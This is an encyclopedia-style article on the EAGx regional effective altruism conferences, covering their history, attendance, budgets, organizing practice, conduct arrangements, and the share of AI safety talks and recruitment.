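# EAGx: locally organized effective altruism conferences and their role in AI safety

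## What EAGx is and how it grew

EAGx is a series of regional conferences in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others through donations or their careers. The problems they work on, called cause areas, include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Local organizers run each conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that works to build the EA community, gives them money, support and the use of the EAGx name. The series began in the United States in 2016 with two one-day events and has since reached every inhabited continent. More than 3,000 people attended in 2025.

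### EA Global, EAGx and EA Summits

CEA backs in-person conferences of three kinds.

| | EA Global | EAGx | EA Summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organizer | CEA's events team | Local organizers, with CEA funding and support | Local organizers, usually with a small CEA grant |
| Who chooses content and admits people | CEA | The local team | The local team, usually without a formal application |
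| Intended audience | People from anywhere who know EA ideas well and are acting on them, or plan to | People from the region who know the core ideas and want to do more with them, plus professionals in related fields | Mostly newcomers |
| Length | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | 1 day |
| Size | Up to about 1,600 | Typically 200–1,000 | 30–300 |

The descriptions of organizers and audiences come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) guidance for applicants on its conference site. The attendance ranges for EAGx and Summits come from CEA's application form for organizers, *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit*. The top figure for EA Global is attendance at the 2025 London conference, which drew 1,596 people and was the largest to that date, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025).

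An EAGx differs from an EA Global in who makes the decisions. At an EAGx, the local team picks the speakers and reads the applications, and it can favour people who live nearby. Size doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Ollie (2022), who ran CEA's programme for community events, pointed out that the 2022 EAGx conferences in Oxford and Boston were both bigger than EA Global London had been in 2019.

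The "x" comes from TEDx, the name under which TED, the American organization known for its short filmed talks, lets local groups stage their own events. CEA likewise uses the "x" for conferences that community members organize. Talks are less central to an EAGx than to a TEDx event. A typical EAGx runs from Friday evening to Sunday and mixes talks and workshops with meetups and one-on-ones, which are short private meetings that attendees book through the conference app. Hutton and Loughhead write in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that they planned on fewer than half of their attendees being in a session at any given time.

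### The first conferences, 2016 to 2019

The first two EAGx conferences took place in Berkeley and Boston, both on 30 April 2016. Both teams had started work only that February. Around 80 people came to the Berkeley event, which a student club ran, and almost 200 came to Boston. A small group called EA Outreach provided the central support. One of its staff, commenting on Shah and Cotra's retrospective of the Berkeley event, called the two conferences "our first EAGx events". EA Outreach had merged into CEA by then, so CEA took over the series within months of its start, and it now dates its support from 2016.

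Other cities followed quickly. Melbourne held EAGxAustralia in 2016, with the philosopher Peter Singer as its best-known speaker. Its topics included indigenous health, animal rights and foreign aid policy (Betteridge, 2016, *Effective Altruism Australia conference*). At Oxford the same year, one attendee went to sessions on career planning, statistics, applied rationality and international development (*Why you should consider going to EA Global*). Australia has held a conference every year since 2016 except 2020 and 2021, which makes Sydney in 2024 the seventh. Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues count it as the eighth in *EAGxAustralasia 2024 Public Report*, perhaps because they include a 2020 Asia-Pacific conference.

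Many of these early events were for beginners. CEA's *EAGxPhilly 2017* page describes a free one-day programme in a Philadelphia lecture room that began with an introduction to effective altruism and moved on to animals and philanthropy. The Berkeley club had also aimed at students new to EA. Of the 89 people who told the club how familiar they were with the movement, 28 had never heard the term or did not really know what it meant. The other 61 could already name its main charities and organizations, or knew as much as the organizers did. Shah and Cotra concluded that at least a third of the audience, and probably half, were not the people they had wanted to reach. They also thought the conference had done less good than the club's ordinary activities.

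CEA came to have its own doubts, and after about a dozen conferences in a year it let the series go quiet in late 2016. When it relaunched EAGx in July 2017, it announced that it would support no more than half a dozen conferences over the next twelve months. They were to last a whole weekend, take place in cities with established groups, and serve people who were already committed or seemed likely to become so. CEA reasoned that the movement had plenty of interested people but too few ways to help the promising ones become fully engaged. A more practical reason was that attendees had complained, often about the same event, both that the content was too elementary and that it was too advanced.

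CEA's undated guide *Run an EAGx conference* describes a series on this modest scale, with three to six conferences a year and 50 to 400 attendees at each. The only 2018 and 2019 conferences that appear on the EA Forum's *EAGx* page, a dated index of posts about the series, are those in Australia, Boston and the Nordic countries.

### Online, then larger than before

The series moved online because of the pandemic. CEA held an EA Global online in March 2020, and attendees rated it well below the usual level. Staff said lessons from it helped EAGxVirtual, held later that year, score about as well as past in-person events. Australia's organizers skipped two years and returned with a conference in Canberra in July 2022.

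CEA changed course again at the start of 2022, widening its programme to include retreats, workshops and other gatherings that community members wanted to run. Its stated aim was to greatly increase the number of good events. EAGx grew too. Oxford, Boston, Prague and Canberra had all held conferences by the time Ollie wrote his update in the middle of the year. He listed eight more between September 2022 and April 2023, in Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam, Berkeley, Latin America, India and the Nordics, and one online, though two of the dates were provisional. The twelve conferences held or planned in little more than a year were at least double the ceiling CEA had set in 2017.

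In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. CEA cut its spending on events. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) reports that engagement with most of CEA's programmes then declined moderately through 2023 and 2024.

The EAGx calendar shows little sign of the contraction. The Latin America and India conferences went ahead in January 2023, and local teams also held conferences that year in Cambridge, Warsaw and the Philippines, as well as the first EAGx in New York. Austin and Toronto joined in 2024, and Toronto's was the first EAGx in Canada. Going by the Forum's index and the Australian organizers' report, local teams announced ten in-person EAGx conferences for 2024. This suggests that CEA kept up the number of conferences and spent less on each one.

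### The recovery in numbers

Li and colleagues report CEA's attendance totals for the two most recent full years. Each person is counted once per row, even if they attended several events. The growth rates here are calculated from those totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAGx | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |
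| Virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% |

Li and colleagues give a growth rate of 20% for EAGx, which their own totals do not support. In a footnote, they explain only that they counted the London EA Student Summit as an "EAGx-like" event, which does not account for the difference. They also list a rise from 36 to 84 highly engaged members of certain university groups as 233%, when it is 133%. The lower EAGx figure is the one to use.

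EAGx therefore reached more people than EA Global in both years but grew the least of the four. In *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, Herbert used the printed 20% as his benchmark and suggested that growth per conference was probably close to zero, since part of the increase came from adding events. But CEA supported ten EAGx conferences in 2025, and if all ten announced for 2024 took place, the number did not rise and the average EAGx grew somewhat.

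At least one did not. The Australian conference had 259 attendees in 2024 and 242 in 2025, by its organizers' own counts.

### Where the conferences are

The largest EAGx conferences are now in continental Europe. The Amsterdam conference drew 517 people in December 2025, up from about 380 at Utrecht the year before, and Herbert ranks it second to Berlin among that year's EAGx events. The Dutch conference has moved between cities, including Rotterdam in 2022, while Berlin has become a regular host.

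In Asia and the Pacific, Australia has the longest record, and its conference is now called Australasian to include New Zealand. Singapore and India have both hosted repeatedly since the 2022 expansion. CEA's regions differ widely in population because it looks for roughly 200 interested people within reach of a conference. The Nordic countries have enough for their own conference, and in 2023 so did East Asia as a whole, which has about fifty times as many people.

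Britain and the United States have had EAGx conferences since the first year, with Oxford and Berkeley both returning in 2026. In these countries, EAGx conferences are held close to CEA's EA Global events in London, New York and San Francisco, so their regional purpose is less obvious than elsewhere. In response, the Berkeley team gave priority to people from the Bay Area and the wider West Coast, while also admitting experienced people from elsewhere who could act as mentors, according to CEA's *EAGxBerkeley 2026* page.

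Latin America instead moved from one regional conference to several smaller ones. In 2025, EAGxLatAm became EAGxCDMX, named after the Spanish abbreviation for Mexico City, and 182 people attended. CEA had reduced travel funding for that event to pay for others, including the first EAGx in Brazil, held in São Paulo. As a result, around 50 applicants to the Mexico City conference cancelled because they could not afford the journey.

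EAGx reached Africa last. By 2023, CEA was discussing an African conference with local organizers, but it described practical obstacles. Likely attendees were scattered across the continent, flights between African countries were very expensive, and visa rules made it hard for many of them to enter South Africa, where more of the others lived. CEA wondered whether several smaller events in different countries might make more sense than one large one. The first EAGx in Nigeria took place in 2025.

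For 2026, CEA scheduled nine EAGx conferences: Mexico City in March, Stockholm for the Nordics in April, Washington in May, Berkeley and Singapore in August, India and Oxford in September, and Berlin and Melbourne in November. The later dates come from CEA's *Upcoming conferences*, a calendar from August. By late October, CEA's site listed only Berlin and Melbourne as upcoming. The attendance figures are forecasts, and a calendar entry is weaker evidence than a retrospective with a head count. The Berkeley team expected around 500 people (*EAGxBerkeley 2026*), and the Berlin team expected more than 500. CEA's *EAGxAustralasia 2026* page advertised over 300 people in Melbourne and "the biggest one yet", which would reverse the 2025 dip.

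### Who attends

The proportion of newcomers varies widely. At Amsterdam in 2025, 53% of attendees were at their first EAGx, while 26% of those who answered the feedback survey at Sydney in 2024 were first-timers. The organizers may have defined first-timers differently, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference between the two audiences. Amsterdam had advertised heavily on social media and could draw on a densely populated part of Europe, whereas Australia has a smaller community that meets at the same conference every year. Hutton and Loughhead's open questions include whether to try to make an EAGx worthwhile for people who come every year, and how to do so.

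First-time EAGx attendees are not necessarily new to effective altruism, since CEA asks for familiarity with the core ideas. Organizers sometimes also admit people who have little interest in the movement but whose professional background would help other attendees. The Berkeley team said it wanted experienced practitioners from AI, biosecurity, global health and policy. For Berlin, CEA lists final-year students and recent graduates as well as organizations that want to hire, and the presence of both groups explains much of what happens in the one-on-ones.

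The gender balance varies between these conferences. Women made up 27% of survey respondents at Sydney in 2024, and 40% at Amsterdam in 2024 and 35% in 2025. At Mexico City in 2025, 60% of the 60 survey respondents were women or non-binary. The organizers there had aimed to balance the speaker list and had women lead every meetup.

Ten years after Berkeley, the bar for admitting beginners is still unsettled. EA Summits have made the question somewhat less pressing, because an EAGx team can now send a curious beginner to a Summit if there is one nearby. CEA supported three Summits in 2024 and nine in 2025, and their programmes assume no background. CEA's *EA Summit* (2026) page for Wellington invites people who are "completely new to effective altruism". The Australian EAGx organizers still admitted a few beginners in 2025 without being sure the event would suit them. One late applicant was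 out of their depth and had a bad time, while several other newcomers had a very good one.

### From EAGxVirtual to EA Connect

EAGxVirtual was created because of the pandemic but continued after it, running again in October 2022 and in November of 2023 and 2024. It had its own organizing team and the usual talks and networking, but unlike the regional conferences in the series, it was not tied to a region.

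In December 2025 CEA held EA Connect, a three-day online conference, at the time of year when EAGxVirtual had usually taken place. Li and colleagues call it the largest event CEA has run, and attendance at virtual events more than doubled that year. CEA ran EA Connect as an outreach event under its own name, and the EAGx label went back to meaning a conference in a particular place. In CEA's model of how people become involved, attending a virtual event counts as exploring effective altruism, the same level as reading several pages of its website, while attending an EAGx counts as active involvement, one level up.

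The two formats can still compete for the same attendees. EA Connect ended five days before EAGxAmsterdam opened, and Herbert suspected that it had satisfied some people who might otherwise have applied to EAGxAmsterdam.

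## How an EAGx is set up, paid for and run

### Applying to CEA

A team that wants to hold an EAGx starts by sending a short form to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Applicants state where and when they would hold the conference, which neighbouring cities or countries it would serve, how many people they expect and why it should happen. CEA wants the last answer to be 100 to 500 words long and to cover weaknesses as well as strengths, and it doesn't expect anyone to spend more than an hour writing it. CEA aims to reply within a month.

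The fullest account of the next steps is five years old. In *Apply now to be an EAGx event organizer*, Grimes (2021) explained that shortlisted teams charted who would be responsible for each task and then had an hour's interview with CEA staff. The lead organizer had to have run projects of similar size and complexity. If two groups applied from the same region, CEA looked for ways to combine them before choosing between them. The winning team had to sign a formal agreement to use the EAGx name.

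The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judges each budget separately. Arthur Malone, who coordinated EAGx teams at the time, explained in a comment on CEA's *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025) that costs depend heavily on local prices and on whether the region already has paid community builders. A student on the team who can book cheap university rooms can change the projected cost by 30%, which may decide whether CEA thinks the conference is worth funding.

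CEA sometimes recruits organizers itself instead of waiting for a local group to come forward. Early in 2026 it advertised for people to run a Bay Area conference that had no confirmed date or venue (*EAGx and Summit events are coming up*).

### What CEA supplies

Besides money, CEA gives organizers its event app, its application and ticketing systems, a page on its conference website and someone to call. In 2021 Grimes also promised eight hours of training and a monthly check-in.

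Niki Kesseler now leads the EAGx team, with Kiryl Shantyka coordinating conferences in Europe and Joey Wei in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Meet the team* from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team* (2026), a CEA job advert, says that CEA staff review each local team's plans, its speaker line-up and how it handles admissions. The advert also lists ten EAGx conferences for the year, one more than CEA's public calendar listed, and at least 23 Summits.

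Relying on a small central team can delay fixes. Applications for the 2025 Australasian conference closed early by mistake. The organizers noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the CEA staff who handle the website were in another time zone and didn't fix it until late that evening. Hutton and Loughhead think they may have lost some attendees as a result.

### The team and its host

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) aims for a paid team of four to six people, who together work up to 1,500 hours over four to eight months. The 2026 UK conference had six roles: a team lead, a volunteer coordinator, and leads for production, content, admissions and communications. The advert, gergo's *We're hiring organisers for EAGxUK 2026*, offered £25 to £29 an hour. Effective Altruism UK's *Team Lead* listing gave the lead's hours as 400 to 650. The lead for Berlin's 2026 conference has about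 520 hours, at €20 or €25 an hour depending on the contract (*Opportunities Board*). CEA offered $38 an hour in the Bay Area.

This is a large change from 2021, when CEA gave each team a £4,500 stipend to split between three or four people. Grimes expected each of them to work 100 to 150 hours, which works out to between £7.50 and £15 an hour. Some organizers still choose to work unpaid, and Malone says CEA tries to make sure nobody feels pressured to.

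A few people working substantial hours seem to get the work done in fewer total hours than a large team. The 2023 Australian conference took 23 organizers 2,440 hours. Four people ran the 2024 one in 1,450 hours, and six ran the 2025 one in about 1,580, a third of which Hutton worked. But each departure does more harm to a small team. The team for the 2023 New York conference lost its communications lead about halfway through, and other members had health problems or changed jobs. The team had formed only five months before the conference, and some members had never met. Several used their own email and task lists instead of the shared ones, so colleagues couldn't always see what was left to do. The EAGxNYC retrospective recommends having more than one person follow every critical task.

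National groups often host because they continue from year to year. Until 2024 the Australian conference passed from one temporary committee to the next. Effective Altruism Australia then took it over, and could own equipment and reclaim sales tax, which saves about 10% on most expenses. In 2024 the team borrowed laptops to show speakers' slides, which went badly. In 2025 it bought three Chromebooks for about what a weekend's hire would have cost. In the Netherlands, Herbert led the Amsterdam conference while co-directing the national group, and rehired the people who had run production and admissions at the Utrecht conference.

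A host needs a defined role, though. New York's city group had a say in decisions, but nobody had spelled out its role, and some tasks got done twice while others lacked support. A permanent host also doesn't guarantee a conference. In April 2026 Herbert had no confirmed funding for 2026 or 2027, and CEA's 2026 calendar has no Dutch event.

### Who pays

CEA's donors pay for most of an EAGx. Tickets and other income covered about 4% of costs across the series in 2023 and about 9% in 2024.

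The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) financial support for EAGx conferences has risen and fallen with its own funding. In 2021 it offered each conference £14,500, including a stipend, and left organizers to raise the rest and avoid a loss. By the following summer, according to Ollie Rodriguez's *CEA's Community Events Programme* (2022), it was offering flexible funding and paying organizers for their time. After FTX collapsed, CEA announced that spending would probably fall. It also cited a drop in the money available from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), partly due to falling stock markets, and the movement's growth, which had given grantmakers more projects to choose from. CEA told people to plan as though they would get no travel grant, and expected to serve fewer meals, charge richer attendees more and perhaps turn away people it would previously have admitted.

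EAGx budgets have fallen since 2023, when CEA estimated that a typical in-person conference cost $150,000 to $500,000, or $300 to $900 per attendee. For 2024 and 2025, Malone gives a range of $70,000 to $280,000, including organizers' pay and travel support. After ticket income, the average cost per attendee fell from about $845 in 2023 to $580 in 2024. Some of the savings came from harder bargaining. The 2024 Nordic team got 45% off its venue contract, which saved about $93,000. CEA also bought a recording kit that teams mail to the next conference.

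After CEA explained its costs in 2023, many readers still found them hard to justify. Most of the argument was about EA Global, which then cost $1,500 to $2,500 per attendee. One reader worked out that $2,000 was enough to hire a London pub for an evening for about 100 people. Others pointed to volunteer-run science-fiction conventions that roughly break even on tickets of $60 to $120. A visitor to the EAGx conference in New York also remarked on the mouthwash and contact lens fluid in the bathrooms.

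CEA's main defence was that the people who benefit most are often students who can't pay, while experienced attendees give more than they get and might not come at full price. That is a reasonable case for a subsidy, but it doesn't establish how large the subsidy should be. CEA also compared EAGx with small retreats it had funded, and found that the retreats cost almost twice as much per person for about the same value. National groups replied that their own retreats cost €160 to €260 per person, while the ones CEA compared averaged just under €1,500. CEA's comparison therefore doesn't show whether EAGx is better value than cheaper retreats like theirs.

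### The venue and the cost per head

Venue and catering took about 70% of the Amsterdam budget, so the choice of building is the main financial decision. Contractors took about 23%. Hutton and Loughhead found universities cheaper and well suited to a mix of talks and small sessions, but bookings have to fit around term and there are fewer venue staff to help. They found conference centres more expensive but easier to deal with, and hotels very expensive and a poor fit.

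A late start makes all of this harder. The New York team didn't have a firm budget until less than four months before its conference. It considered over 150 venues and contacted more than 40. It had almost signed with one when another conference, likely to compete for the same speakers and attendees, announced the same date. Some attendees thought the venue it eventually chose looked extravagant, though it was the cheapest that fitted the remaining dates. The venue charged a package price per person that covered far more than food, so every late admission or cancellation changed the bill. Malone, who led the team before joining CEA, spent about 50 hours looking for savings and found at least $5,000. Those hours cost $1,900 at $38 an hour and left less time for other work.

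The cost per attendee fell by €199 between the two most recent Dutch conferences. Utrecht in 2024 had about 380 attendees at €586 each, or roughly €223,000 in total, and Amsterdam in 2025 had 517 at €387 each, or roughly €200,000. Herbert attributes the drop to spreading fixed costs, such as the venue, sound equipment and catering minimums, over more people. That explains only part of it, because the total bill also fell by about a tenth, which a larger crowd can't explain. If only 380 people had come to Amsterdam and the bill had stayed the same, the cost per person would have been about €527. On that assumption, the cheaper event accounts for about €60 of the saving and the larger crowd for about €139. The crowd's actual share was smaller, because feeding 137 fewer people would have lowered the bill.

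Fixed costs raise the cost per attendee when attendance drops. Hutton and Loughhead give A$683, A$655 and A$577 per attendee for three years of the Australasian conference. If those figures run from newest to oldest, as their catering scores do, the cost per attendee has risen every year since 2023. Between 2024 and 2025, the implied total fell slightly, from about A$170,000 to A$165,000, but 17 fewer people came, so the cost per attendee rose by 4%.

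| | Attendees | Total cost | Cost per attendee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utrecht 2024 | about 380 | about €223,000 | €586 |
| Amsterdam 2025 | 517 | about €200,000 | €387 |
| Australasia 2025, without travel support | 242 | about A$165,000 | A$683 (US$452) |
| Mexico City 2025, without travel support | 182 | about $80,000 | $442 |
| Mexico City 2025, with travel support | 182 | about $121,000 | $664 |

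The Mexico City conference, by contrast, spent only 31% of its budget on venue and food, about the same as on organizers' pay, and a third on travel support, even after CEA had reduced that support. Without travel support, the three 2025 conferences cost about the same per person, since Amsterdam's €387 was worth about $450 at the time and could only have included a little travel support. Published costs are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether they include travel.

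Filling a venue lowers the cost per person but makes it louder. More people came to the Amsterdam conference than the team had expected, and the areas for one-on-ones were too noisy for proper conversation. Sound also leaked between rooms. This is a serious problem because people attend mainly to talk to each other, so organizers should check a venue's acoustics before signing a contract.

The date matters too. Attendees rated the date of the Amsterdam conference 4.07, down from 4.30 for Utrecht's, and complained that mid-December clashed with exams and holidays. New York's organizers, who held their conference two months before an EA Global in Boston, advise scheduling an EAGx as far from EA Global as possible.

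### Promotion

Herbert's strongest advice to other organizers is to pay for professional marketing. The Amsterdam team hired one firm for strategy and design and another to run Instagram adverts, and applications rose 59%, from 570 to 906. Herbert estimated in the comments that marketing accounted for 30–35% of the increase, with a range of 20–50%, or roughly 70 to 170 of the 336 extra applications.

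The upper half of that range looks too high. The adverts got 709 people to submit a form that Instagram had pre-filled with their names and email addresses. Most of them received two follow-up emails, and only 30 to 40 clicked through to the application page. Herbert assumed that 5–15% of the 709 eventually applied, which would be 35 to 105 people. To reach even 35, nearly everyone who clicked would have had to apply, unless others found the page later. Herbert guessed that LinkedIn posts and campus posters might add a few dozen more.

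The feedback survey provides little evidence that the adverts worked. Of the 98 people who said how they had heard of the conference, about 2% named Instagram ads and about 3% named LinkedIn, which is two or three people each. Herbert objects that newcomers may be less likely to fill in surveys, and that someone who sees an advert and later hears from a friend will credit the friend. Both objections are plausible, but they only explain why evidence might be missing. Amsterdam is also better known than Utrecht, which may have brought in applicants without any advertising.

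The adverts themselves were cheap. Herbert gives the spending as €4,176 in one place and about €3,200 in another, but doesn't give the two firms' total charges. At that price, adverts are worth trying, provided the team can trace the results. Herbert suggests matching the 709 email addresses against the list of applicants, which would take little work and give a minimum count of applicants who came through the adverts.

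The Australasian organizers approached people directly on LinkedIn and believe this brought seven people who wouldn't otherwise have come, at about A$160 each. Mexico City's adverts appeared on screens more than 500,000 times, but fewer local people signed up than the team had hoped. The team concluded that it had started too late and that its early adverts had too little information for people new to effective altruism.

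### Admissions, the weekend and the write-up

People apply to attend and, once the local team accepts them, register by buying a ticket or making a donation. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* page gives a target of two weeks for a decision. The two steps confuse people. Some New York applicants ignored reminders to register because they mistook them for reminders to apply. Applications also bunch up at the deadline, so several people need to be free to read them. The New York team had put many qualified applicants from elsewhere on a waiting list to keep room for locals, before finding that locals were applying late.

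The Australasian team received several fake applications from people trying to get travel support paid in advance, and warns other organizers to look out for them.

Most of the lessons from the weekend itself are small and practical:

- **Seats.** In New York, 20–60% of the people who had reserved a place at some sessions didn't turn up, while others stayed away because the app showed the session as full. The organizers suggest dropping reservations.
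- **Food.** After trouble with nut allergens at two of the previous three conferences, the 2025 Australasian menu was entirely vegan and nut-free. Attendees rated it 8.41 out of 10, up from 7.31.
- **Friday night.** The same team replaced its opening keynote with a fair where organizations recruit and explain their work. Each one first had 30 to 45 seconds on stage, so people knew whom to look for.
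- **Closing time.** New York served no dinner on Saturday or Sunday and its venue was nearly empty after eight, but staff couldn't close up until the last attendee had gone. Shutting early would have saved overtime fees.
- **Recordings.** Most EAGx talks on CEA's YouTube channel had under 100 views, so New York had volunteers film only the speakers who asked. This saved over $5,000.

Organizers keep working after the conference. Berlin's team lead, for example, has a contract until January 2027 for a conference in mid-November. Organizers survey attendees, settle the accounts and often publish a retrospective. CEA hasn't published a consolidated guide to costs, so these retrospectives are the best place for a new team to find a real budget.

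### Conduct and complaints

CEA's Community Health team takes reports about problems anywhere in the movement. Anyone can contact Julia Wise, who leads it, or one of three community liaisons through online forms that are anonymous by default. Team members also attend conferences as the named contact person. One member who had done this many times offered to do it for a future UK event or to suggest someone else. The 2022 Berlin conference put up posters with the support team's contact details, and EA Global copied the idea.

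Local organizers have the most power before the event, when they decide whom to admit. The New York conference had a few incidents, largely involving one person. The organizers say they dealt with them fairly quickly, but that more careful checks at admission might have prevented them. They don't describe what happened or what action they took, so other teams can learn little about sanctions. People also tried to get in without registering, some at the suggestion of admitted attendees, and organizers can't exclude anyone if they don't know who is in the building.

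These arrangements matter more because seven women connected to effective altruism have reported harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the community, according to *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, a TIME investigation (Alter, 2023). The allegations concern the movement in general, but an EAGx needs care because it encourages strangers to meet in private, and often one of them is a student and the other hires or gives out grants. A student in that position may not want to complain to a local organizer who knows both people, which is a good reason to have a contact person from outside the team. The Community Health team is outside the local team but part of CEA, which funds the conference. This lets CEA put pressure on organizers who handle a complaint badly, but someone whose complaint is about CEA itself would need to go elsewhere.

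## AI safety talks and recruitment at EAGx

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, through technical research, government policy or the practices of AI companies. It is one of several causes on the programme of a typical EAGx, and people in the movement have argued for years about how much attention it should get. No count of AI sessions across the whole series appears to exist, so the evidence comes from a few individual programmes.

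### How much of the programme is about AI

The 2022 Forum post *EA is more than longtermism* used funding figures to argue that the movement had not narrowed to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A critic countered that topics at that year's EA Global and EAGx conferences favoured AI and other long-term causes by about 3 to 1. The critic added that every EAGx attendee had received an official email asking them to pre-order William MacAskill's book on longtermism.

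Another reader tried to check the ratio but couldn't find the EAGx agendas, so they counted sessions at EA Global London instead. They found twelve on long-term causes and nine on other causes, a ratio of 4:3, and left out sessions that fitted neither group. Only four of the 21 titles were plainly about AI. Several others were about biosecurity or recruiting people to longtermist work.

*EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* reports a count from EAGx Boston in the same period. A participant filtered the official app's agenda and found five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI. The count left out biosecurity and other long-term causes, so it doesn't directly test the 3:1 claim, but it does show that AI didn't dominate in Boston.

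The best recent evidence is from Amsterdam, where EA Netherlands (2025) published the full line-up before applications closed. The line-up contains 31 sessions, not counting repeated entries.

| Subject | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| AI | 6 |
| Other catastrophic risks | 2 |
| Global health, development and wellbeing | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 4 |
| Climate | 2 |
| Giving and movement building | 5 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
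| Skills and careers | 6 |
| Sessions for first-timers | 2 |

AI had six sessions, more than any other cause, but these made up only 19% of the programme. One of them was about using AI to forecast catastrophes, and without it the share falls to 16%. Of the five headline sessions, one was about AI, three were about global development or wellbeing, and one was about whether insects can suffer. AI was more prominent in the early publicity, since two of the first six speakers EAGxAmsterdam (2025) announced were there to talk about it.

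The Amsterdam sessions covered when very capable AI might arrive, international agreements, the state of AI governance, policy careers in the EU and how to run a local AI safety group. None was on technical research, so anyone who wanted to learn how researchers test or train models would have had to find a researcher to ask.

The 2026 programmes are harder to check because organizers put the detailed agendas in a conference app that only attendees can open. CEA's listing for Washington, *EAGxDC 2026* (2026), names AI governance first among its topics, ahead of global health, public policy and biosecurity, and suggests the conference as a place to meet peers in the field. However, an AI system wrote the listing, according to a note on the page, so the order of topics may mean little. The Berkeley organizers promised "a diverse range of cause areas" (EAGxBerkeley, 2026), and the Singapore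 page describes a standard mix of talks, workshops and meetups. Neither description is detailed enough to estimate how much of the programme covers AI safety.

Attendees may want more AI content than they get. In New York in 2023, interest in AI safety and governance far exceeded interest in other causes, and the team had to look for experienced AI professionals to speak at short notice. The team hadn't announced speakers in advance, and the EAGxNYC retrospective suggests that publicizing the non-AI sessions earlier might have drawn more applicants interested in other causes. A team that wants a mixed audience should therefore announce a mixed programme before applications close, as Amsterdam did.

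For recruitment, a talk matters mainly to the people who attend it, because few people watch the recordings that CEA puts on YouTube. It is unclear how many of the recorded talks are about AI. The New York team filmed speakers only on request, reasoning that a speaker who wants a recording will benefit from it more than anyone else. A few attendees complained that they couldn't catch up on talks they had missed.

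### From an application to a job in the field

Newcomers start by filling out a form about their interests and their involvement with effective altruism. The form takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to CEA's *EAGxSingapore 2026* (2026) page. Applicants must be at least 18, but they don't need a background in AI. Students could attend the Berkeley conference for free, while the default ticket was $150.

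Talks often lead attendees to apply to other programs. For example, Antonia Briel, who gave a session on AI policy careers in Amsterdam, works for the Talos Network, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI governance in Europe. According to EA Netherlands, the network has launched more than 100 people into such roles. Attendees could also go to speakers' office hours, an AI safety meetup, or a session for first-timers on how to book one-on-ones.

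Attendees get access to the app one or two weeks before the conference. They write a profile that covers what they do, what they want to discuss and what they can offer, and CEA advises them to start requesting meetings before they arrive. Beginners may not know whom to ask, so the New York team flagged likely mentors and mentees while reading applications and sent each group a list of people in the other. One mentor received fifteen names and invited them all to a joint one-hour session early in the conference, which most of them attended. The mentor thought this was a much better use of time, and some of the follow-up one-on-ones were more productive as a result. Other teams could do the same for AI safety, where newcomers tend to outnumber experienced people.

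Organizations look for applicants at the opportunity fair. New York's fair had 20 organizations, and Berkeley scheduled two hours for its fair on the opening evening. In CEA's *Getting organizational value from EA conferences*, the events team encouraged organizations to use EA Global and EAGx to find hires, grantees and funders.

Most newcomers still need training after the conference. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, asked 38 people who run leading organizations in the field how applicants could prepare. *Survey results* reports that they most often mentioned BlueDot's online courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Except for technical research, several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough AI background for someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. The newsletter's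 author separately recommended EA Global for meeting employers, and didn't mention EAGx.

One attendee of EAGxSingapore in 2022 later got into SERI MATS, now called MATS. The attendee told CEA that without the conference they would never have received funding for independent research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would not "have the courage to apply to SERI MATS".

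CEA collected this answer in February or March 2023, several months after the conference. By then the attendee already had the grant and the place on the programme, whereas attendees surveyed on the last day can only report what they hope to do. The claim that neither would have happened without the conference is still the attendee's own guess, and CEA published it as one of the best stories from about 500 respondents. It shows that an EAGx can start a career in AI safety, but not how often this happens.

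Another respondent to the same survey credited fellow AI safety researchers with helping them enter the field, explore research agendas and plan a trip to the United States. CEA doesn't say which event the respondent attended, and the survey also covered small retreats, so it may not have been an EAGx.

### What surveys of the field show

The case for funding this kind of recruitment comes largely from Coefficient Giving, whose capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. CEA is one of the team's biggest grantees. Asya, who works on the team, argues that people can nearly double their lifetime impact if they take a little time from direct work and persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for life.

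The argument depends on whether anyone can reliably persuade people to change careers. Asya's main evidence is a pair of surveys from 2020 and 2023, in which the team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked for their top four influences, so they could name a partner or curiosity.

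In 2023, 38 of the 329 respondents (12%) listed EA Global or EAGx, which put conferences third behind university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%). The published table combines the two conference series, so EAGx's share of the 12% is unknown. Only six people listed SERI MATS, but it was still new, and people who went there because of a conference could have listed the conference.

The 12% figure is substantial, because a respondent who recalled an influence unprompted and ranked it in their top four probably did value it. However, the sample consisted of people who had entered the field or looked likely to, so it can't show how many others went to the same conferences and did something else. The team also ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. Asya adds the career stories of eight people doing work she considers high-impact. The summaries repeatedly mention workshops, retreats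 and student groups, but never an EA Global or EAGx. The most similar event they mention is an online student summit that CEA ran in 2020.

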